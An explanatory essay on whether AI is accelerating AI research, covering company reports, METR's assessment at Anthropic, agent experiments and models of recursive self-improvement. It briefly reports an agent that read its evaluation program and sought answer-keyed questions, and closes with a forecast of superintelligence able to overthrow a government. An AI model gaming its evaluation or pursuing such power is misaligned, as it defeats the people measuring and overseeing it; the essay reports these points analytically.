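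AI researchers prepare data, choose an architecture, write the training code, run the training, evaluate the result and decide what to try next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a rough idea of where models contribute at the company by sorting its coding agents' output by the type of research work it served. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output of every type had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

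### Faster training code

Google has used a language model to speed up the training of the model's successors. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger et al., 2025) keeps a database of programs and their scores. In each step, it puts some of these programs into a prompt, and Gemini models propose edits. An automatic evaluator then runs the edited programs, and AlphaEvolve adds the promising ones to the database.

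One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved is used to train Gemini. Google's chips multiply large tables of numbers faster if software first cuts the tables into tiles of the right size, which depends on the table's shape. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing that size. The multiplication ran 23% faster on average than with the engineers' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. A 23% speed-up saves about 19% of an operation's time, so the multiplication must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

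A Gemini model therefore helped train later Gemini models. But halving the training time would take about 69 savings of this size, each from a different part of the code. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each pass through the loop takes months.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much larger effect on a smaller task. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

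The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing models is more useful. They all start from the same code, so the test somewhat resembles a swap test, and it supports the fourth premise for this kind of work. However, it doesn't show why the later models were better. People directed their development, which also used more compute, better data and more help from AI.

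The amount of code researchers write is a poor measure of their progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A reader of a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what such a rise could mean. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each step of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. If coding took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work, which would double both the research and the code. Because the code increased eightfold, researchers probably now use much more of it for each step.

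Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they aren't equivalent to four years of AI research.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are also hard to interpret. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that informal reports from staff had reached about 12 times by November. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because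 the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

### Data and architecture

Work on data often means finding out why a model learned the wrong thing. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that had to improve a Gemma model with 4 billion weights on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The agent read the evaluation program, looked for other questions with answer keys and trained a first version. This version scored zero on a sample of 20 questions because it had learned to copy the instructions instead of answering. The agent changed the format of the training data, retrained the model and chose a version that scored 30.13% on the full test.

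Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, and the standard error was 2.17 points, so the final model was only slightly better than chance. The agent's diagnosis is more impressive, because the bootstrapping argument depends on a system that can work out why a run failed.

PostTrainBench measures this work more broadly. An agent receives a small pre-trained model and a limited budget, and tries to improve the model's scores in areas such as mathematics, coding and tool use. In November 2026, the agent in *TrainExplorer* (2026) outscored every earlier agent in the comparison on all four starting models. On one of them it reached a weighted score of 35.66, compared with 31.91 for the next best agent. When it trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, the model's code generation score came close to the 68.90% achieved by the version that Qwen's own developers had post-trained.

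There is less evidence about architecture. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He et al., 2026) says that autonomous research on small models has mostly adjusted the numerical settings of an existing architecture and its optimizer. It also cites *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka, Jiang et al., 2025), which found that agents struggled to reproduce known improvements to a small model's training, even with detailed hints.

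People invented the most important architectures in use today, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and the Transformer. But as Anthropic points out, ideas of this importance arrive years apart. Capable research agents have existed for perhaps a year, so the fact that they haven't yet had a comparable idea is only weak evidence that they can't.

### Four rounds of post-training without people

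Shi and colleagues at Amazon built a system that chooses both the data and the training method, and ran it on a much larger model than most experiments of this kind use. The system post-trained a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights for an Nvidia competition made up of logic puzzles that require working out a hidden rule and applying it.

People wrote and checked the initial training code. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from fresh copies of that code. One ran it unchanged, to measure how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change. Those seven edited the data and the training settings, launched training runs, fixed errors and reported their results. Another agent summarised the reports, and a "meta agent" used the summary to rewrite the instructions for the next round, which included a list of approaches that had failed.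 Nobody intervened until the final submission.

Only the instructions changed from one round to the next. The agents kept no memory of earlier rounds, and a successful recipe never replaced the original code. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents that passed unfinished work to one another, but that design failed because unnoticed differences built up along with the intended changes.

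| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | Training code written by people |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Better basic training settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combining improvements and allowing for luck |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Extra training on the weakest type of puzzle |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Rebalancing the data |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system's model came eighth out of roughly 4,000.

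In the third round, the agents found training data that raised the model's score on equation puzzles, long its weak point, from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall internal score reached a record, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When the system then gave these puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent concluded that the internal score had become misleading. For the fourth round, it asked for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the leaderboard score.

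Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. The meta agent found out for itself that one measure had failed, but the researchers had given it permanent rules to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores.

The leaderboard also guided the search, so 0.86 is not an independent score. The last two rounds added only 0.01 each. Shi and colleagues ran the campaign once. They have also used the system on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but have no human results for comparison there. The experiment supports the first premise, since the agents' changes took a fairly large model from 0.80 to nearly the best human result. It doesn't test the fourth, because the improved model was never used as one of the agents.

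### Keeping experiments running

Large training runs can fail in many ways, and researchers spend much of their day finding out why. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting after another, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

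OpenAI's estimates over many tasks are more informative than a single success, which may be unusual. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) compared how often agents finished research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users.

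These figures come from real work rather than a benchmark, which makes them more relevant but harder to compare over time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The rise understates the agents' improvement if researchers now hand over harder work, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks suit an agent.

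A 46% success rate is very useful to a researcher who can step in when the agent gets stuck, but much less useful in a closed loop. Suppose a project requires success at ten such tasks and the agent gets one try at each. If the results are independent, its chance of finishing without help is 0.46¹⁰, or about one in 2,400. At 79% per task, the chance is about 9%. An agent that notices its failures and tries again can do much better, so its ability to judge its own results matters as much as its success rate.

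At the moment, people often have to step in to help the models complete tasks. OpenAI reported in September that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built the "automated research intern" it had been aiming for. By this it means AI that people direct and that can handle clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would occupy a skilled person for several days. The two findings are compatible because this definition allows for human help.

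Benchmarks give higher estimates of models' ability than company data do. Benchmark results are often expressed as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model completes at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with internal company data. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times the one implied by OpenAI's data and 41 times the one implied by Google's. Benchmark tasks differ from company tasks because people choose them partly for whether a program can score them. The company data are the better guide for a self-improvement loop that has to do all of a laboratory's work.

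### Experiments with a score to beat

Models do best as experimenters when someone else has set the goal and decided how to score the results. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In these experiments, the strong model learns from the weak model's judgments, which are often wrong. A method's result is the share it recovers of the gap between the weak model's own score and the score the strong model gets when it learns from correct answers.

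For example, if the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that recovers a quarter of the gap scores 65%. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with one another.

The comparison was uneven because the agents spent 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people. But nobody would have assigned 20 people to the problem for a week at that price, and agents are easy to add. A more serious limitation is that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents' task was to raise a score.

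*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions with no numerical score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers, which no model could have seen in training or found online. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer each question and write a paper, and the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers.

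The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, describes what went wrong. The agents suggested some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When their own automatic reviews found faults, many of which the human reviewers later found too, the agents added caveats to the paper instead of doing different experiments. Both runs used less than half of the budget for model calls.

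The sample was very small, at two papers. The reviewers also knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The essay acknowledges both problems, and also that its writers already had a well-known position on recursive self-improvement. One reader pointed out that budgeting time and deciding when to abandon an idea depend partly on the harness, so a better harness might fix some of the failures without a better model. The researchers disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or got locked into their first framing of the problem.

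Together, the study and Anthropic's project suggest that a reliable score makes a large difference. If an agent abandons a good idea too early, a score that stops rising alerts it to a mistake it would otherwise have to notice by itself.

### Designing evaluations

Evaluation is itself a research task, because someone has to decide what to measure before anything can be scored. Models already help with narrower checks. An automatic Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Models can also reproduce published results from the original code and data. On CORE-Bench, which tests this, their scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect 15 months later.

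Inventing a useful evaluation is harder for language models than doing tasks with a clear measure of success. METR extended its tests of research ability in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of the new tasks, in which models designed evaluations and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Progress remained rapid on tasks with a clear measure of success.

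### What people still supply

People contributed to every one of these successes. They chose Anthropic's supervision problem and wrote its scoring rubric, and they wrote the code and permanent rules that Shi and colleagues' agents worked from. According to the September report, people at OpenAI still choose the research goals and which findings to follow up. They also decide when to scale up a system, stop work on it or release it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November the company still described humans as "central to AI development".

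Some of this work exists only because AI has made other work faster. Anthropic's engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck. Its staff also have far more ideas and prototypes than time to pursue them. Automatic review may relieve the bottleneck, but someone has to choose which ideas to pursue, and the number of choices grows as experiments become easier to run.

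OpenAI researchers now ask their colleagues for technical help less often. They used to post questions in a help channel for other teams to answer, and several teams held office hours for people whose experiments had failed. Posts and attendance have both declined, and one team has stopped holding office hours. OpenAI attributes this to agents, which are good at troubleshooting its internal systems.

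Much of what remains is research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Anthropic also counts knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end as part of it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did badly on all of these.

### Whether taste is a lasting barrier

One reason to expect a lasting barrier is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check each answer. As Newsroom America's article notes, it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. An agent can attempt thousands of programming problems in a day and have each solution checked. A company may choose the design of its largest model about once a year and never learns how the rejected designs would have turned out, so such decisions provide very few training examples.

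Language models may not develop research taste just because they developed other abilities. Anthropic accepts that more compute and data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. In that case, progress towards a closed loop would depend on a new idea, which people might have to supply.

Anthropic's main counterargument is that language models have learned to do other things that once seemed beyond them, such as explaining why a joke is funny, working out what another person believes and solving linguistic riddles. Taste may be another skill that models lack for a time and then acquire. This is a reasonable prior, but the examples are not a random sample, because people remember the weaknesses that models have overcome more easily than those that remain.

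Anthropic's next-step test is more direct evidence. It used 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026. In each, a person investigating an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, had gone in an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

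With 129 moments, the 95% interval around 64% runs from about 56% to 72%, so sampling error could account for part of the rise. How the moments were selected matters more, because the person had made a poor choice in every one of them, which made it easier for a model to win. On another 127 moments when the person's choice was already strong, the models won about 20% of the time. If the best model also wins 20% of those, it would do better than people half the time only if they chose poorly at about two-thirds of all moments. The judge was also a Claude model, and may share some of the preferences of the models it judged.

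The test does show improvement on the same difficult moments within about five months. Claude also improved on a separate measure, its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, which rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026, though again a Claude model did the judging. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. Such an extrapolation assumes that AI will learn to do the remaining tasks as quickly as it learned the ones people have already handed over. If people hand over the easiest tasks first, the forecast date will be too early.

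The two sides may partly be talking about different decisions. Researchers choosing the next step in an investigation get feedback within hours, and companies now have records of many such choices and their results. Developers could train models on those records much as they do on programming problems, so models will probably acquire this kind of taste too. It may take years to find out whether a choice of research programme was right. Models might still get better at making that choice by learning from the shorter decisions, or from old papers and their later influence, but no experiment has yet shown this.

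A loop can also make up for poor taste by running more experiments. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas works, compared with one in 20 of a model's. On average, the model needs 20 experiments for each success, and the expert needs five. If an experiment takes five minutes, the model finds something useful in under two hours. If each experiment occupies a large cluster for two weeks, the model needs 40 weeks of the cluster's time, and the expert needs ten. Shi and colleagues estimate that one run of their 30-billion-weight model costs roughly a thousand times as much as a run at the scale most autonomous research uses. Testing ideas on small models first would help only if the results carried over to large ones, and in the supervision project they did not carry over cleanly.

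Taste therefore matters most where experiments are expensive, which is also where companies make their most important decisions about new models. Where experiments are cheaper, progress can continue without it. Anthropic argues that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also argues that AI would speed up research even if Claude never developed good taste, because each researcher could direct far more work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is consistent with this. It estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed while people still choose the direction.

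## Whether the gains would compound

Progress at Anthropic could double in speed once and then stay at the new pace. It could also keep speeding up, or slow down again as the easy improvements run out. The outcome depends mostly on the fifth premise, that gains feed back faster than further progress gets harder. The sixth, that compute and data suffice, affects how long an acceleration could last.

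### A model with one exponent

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when developers can train an equally good model with half the compute. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of computers stays the same. In the simplest model, the growth rate of A then depends only on A:

growth rate of A = k × A^(r − 1)

Here k is a constant, and r measures the balance between two effects of better software. Better software gives the loop more or faster researchers, but the remaining discoveries are harder because the loop has already made the easiest ones. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and A grows at a steady rate. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

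Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first takes six months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 21 months | 121 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 87% as long | 1.7 months | 35 months |

If r is 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them take only about 46 months in total (6 ÷ (1 − 0.87)). According to the equation, A becomes infinite at that point. If r is 0.8, A still grows a thousandfold, but takes ten years to do so.

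Real software would never reach the 46-month limit, because the 25th doubling would have to take less than a week, and training one large model takes longer than that. Some software also has little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at 50% efficiency, which can only become twice as fast. And r may fall as discoveries get harder. A value of r above 1 therefore predicts a period of acceleration, which could last for two doublings or twenty.

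### Estimates of r

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a model in which two exponents determine r:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is research effort and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, the same effort brings smaller and smaller percentage gains as A rises. The other exponent, λ, is at most 1 and reflects how well research can be done in parallel. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast.

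Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. If F grows in proportion to A, r equals φ + λ. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.7, for example, r is 1.2. Burtsev cites a July 2026 report in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI does all the research.

Nobody can observe φ and λ directly, but past growth rates can be used to estimate λ ÷ (1 − φ), which economists call the return to research. When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the return equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both software efficiency and research effort have tripled each year, so the return is 1, which is on the boundary.

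That result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and dividing each by the same growth in research effort gives a wide range of returns.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pre-training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
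| Pre-training, the estimate they use | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All of training, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All of training, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth in research effort is also uncertain. If effort had only doubled each year, every return in the table would be about 1.6 times as high. Older work is also inconclusive. According to Whitfill and Wu, a 2024 survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found that φ + λ could be above 1, but the evidence was imperfect and varied by field.

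The evidence about φ alone is better. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort, so φ is well below 1. A self-improvement loop would need its own growing supply of AI researchers to make up for this.

### When the researchers have to wait for experiments

More AI researchers won't speed up research in proportion if they have to share the same computers for their experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher.

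When σ is above 1, research labour and compute are substitutes, so researchers can make up for scarce compute by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and extra researchers mostly produce ideas that have to wait to be tested. The table shows how much research effort rises if labour increases but compute for experiments does not, assuming the two are equally important.

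| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, research effort is 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/K), where L is labour and K is compute. Unlimited labour reduces 1/L to zero but doesn't change 1/K, so effort at most doubles. When σ is 0.8, the cap is a 16-fold increase, which allows a large acceleration before compute stops it.

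The value of σ also changes r. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.7, r approaches 1.2 if σ is above 1, equals 0.85 if σ is exactly 1, and approaches 0.5 if σ is below 1. So the same returns to research could produce either an acceleration or a slowdown.

The same choice affects estimates of researchers' productivity. The earlier calculation, in which Anthropic's eightfold increase in code at most doubled research output, assumed that coding and other work can't replace each other at all. In a July note for METR, Kwa (2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 instead and gets a 2.83-fold increase, the square root of 8.

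### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay in those years, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee, as we would expect if compute can replace labour. A regression on 27 yearly observations gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

The second specification counts experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. If research compute grows a hundredfold but the largest models also need a hundred times as much, a laboratory can run no more of these experiments than before. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than pay, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without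 adding large experiments would not speed up progress.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had data on only four companies, and the headcounts did not separate researchers from other staff. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent $1 on research compute for every $3 on training compute in every year. That ratio came from a news report on OpenAI's spending in 2024.

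An error in the assumed ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio were constant. If the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, but such a large gap between the estimates suggests that outsiders know little about this ratio.

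The first specification has the better data. However, adding the size of the largest training runs to the regression completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. A lot depends on whether results from small experiments carry over to large models. If AI gets better at predicting large runs from small ones, a shortage of compute will hold it back less than it held back people.

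### Where an acceleration could stall

Compute for experiments is one of several possible bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues describe in their July 2026 paper, which they revised in September:

- **Human labour.** If AI can't do some part of the work, such as choosing research directions, people will limit the pace however fast the rest becomes.
- **Compute for running AI researchers.** In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.
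- **Data.** Better filtering of pre-training text probably helps only once. New tasks for reinforcement learning may be easier to keep supplying, especially if AI can design them.
- **Training compute.** Better algorithms may pay off fully only in larger training runs.

In an extreme version of the last problem, a model's capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more computers.

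Some evidence supports a milder version, since algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. But researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have the compute for them. If their compute had been fixed, they might have found other kinds of improvement.

AI might also speed up only part of the research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each need 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Even if AI reduced it to zero, the other process would still need 50 units, so overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited gain a "growth spurt". They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, so self-improvement could make AI much better at optimising code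 without making it much better at the rest of AI research.

The calculations so far assume a fixed supply of computers, but revenue from better models can buy more. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8 times a year. Some of this acceleration comes from a change in the mix of companies. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold, so total revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth speeds up.

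Money can't always buy compute quickly, either. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Whitfill and Cunningham wrote in a July note for METR that there is no overwhelming evidence for any of these bottlenecks, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This seems right. Each bottleneck is plausible, but no one knows when, or at what level of ability, it would stop progress.

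### How strong the feedback was by mid-2026

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly calculated whether the feedback is already strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Past results suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points to keep progress from slowing. The threshold is therefore about 15% more research effort per point.

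One estimate of the actual effect compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Even a fourfold rise, which is probably an overestimate, works out to about 9% per point over 16 points, which is below the threshold.

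However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models may have a larger effect per point. The threshold depends on the return to research. If the return were 2.1, the highest estimate in the earlier table, 7% per point would be enough, while a return of 0.8 would require about 19%.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the closest thing to a direct measurement of acceleration inside an AI company. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers in while preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

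METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

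The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in the last year as it used to make in two.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look too fast. Another is that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

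Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress, an explanation that the released models alone would allow. He notes that adding the newest internal models raised the estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But many of the benchmarks are close to saturation, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

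### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

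The 80% figure is much harder to check than the change in speed. Epoch AI, the research group behind the public index, found that several measures of AI progress had already accelerated around 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI contributed little to research then, so a new training method can apparently produce an acceleration by itself. METR may have had good evidence against a similar explanation this time, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted its reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI.

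Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. These are some of the data outside economists most need to estimate r. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

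METR was not fully independent. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's own figures were similar. In August, it said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR used the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low.

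A doubling in speed does not show that r is above 1. The simple model starts with AI already doing all the research, whereas Anthropic has been moving from human to AI labour. If AI multiplies a company's research labour by ten, progress speeds up even when r is 0.8, but it would then slow down again unless something else kept the labour growing. To find out if r is above 1, researchers would need to see whether progress keeps speeding up once AI does most of the work.

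### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much AI must be speeding up researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If progress doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, so it is improving three times as fast. If software instead used to contribute two-thirds of the progress, it must be improving 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

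Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and compute are equally important and that σ is 1, so speeding up software progress by a factor of two to three takes four to nine times as much labour. The remaining improvements also become harder to find after several months at this pace, so Cotra estimates that AI now multiplies research labour by about ten.

Cotra compares the tenfold gain to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which would be worth more than hiring ten times as many people. The figure is close to the twelvefold gain that staff informally report.

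In Cotra's view, the acceleration could then build on itself. If it does, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

The labour estimate is useful even if the extrapolation is wrong. If σ were 0.5, as in the earlier table, unlimited labour could only double research effort, which is probably too little to make software improve 2.5 or three times as fast. So if METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, labour and compute can't be such strong complements, at least for now. The agreement with staff reports is weaker evidence, because a different σ would give a different figure.

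The figures staff reported, which rose about threefold between March and November, can also be compared with the threshold of 15% per point. If labour were all of research effort, that rise would meet the threshold as long as the models gained no more than seven points on the index over the same period. If labour were half, as in Cotra's model, the limit would be between three and four points. At their average pace since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the models would have gained about seven points in that time, and METR estimates that they have recently been improving faster than that. The feedback therefore looks close to the threshold at best, and the extrapolation requires it to be above the threshold and stay there.

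### What forecasters expect

Most forecasters did not expect this much acceleration so soon. In August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute combined with software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. In February 2026, Kwa's simple model, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicted 99% automation of AI research in around 2032. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

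Some later forecasts are much more aggressive. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Patel says that Christiano, another AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development. Patel is somewhat more cautious, and says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030.

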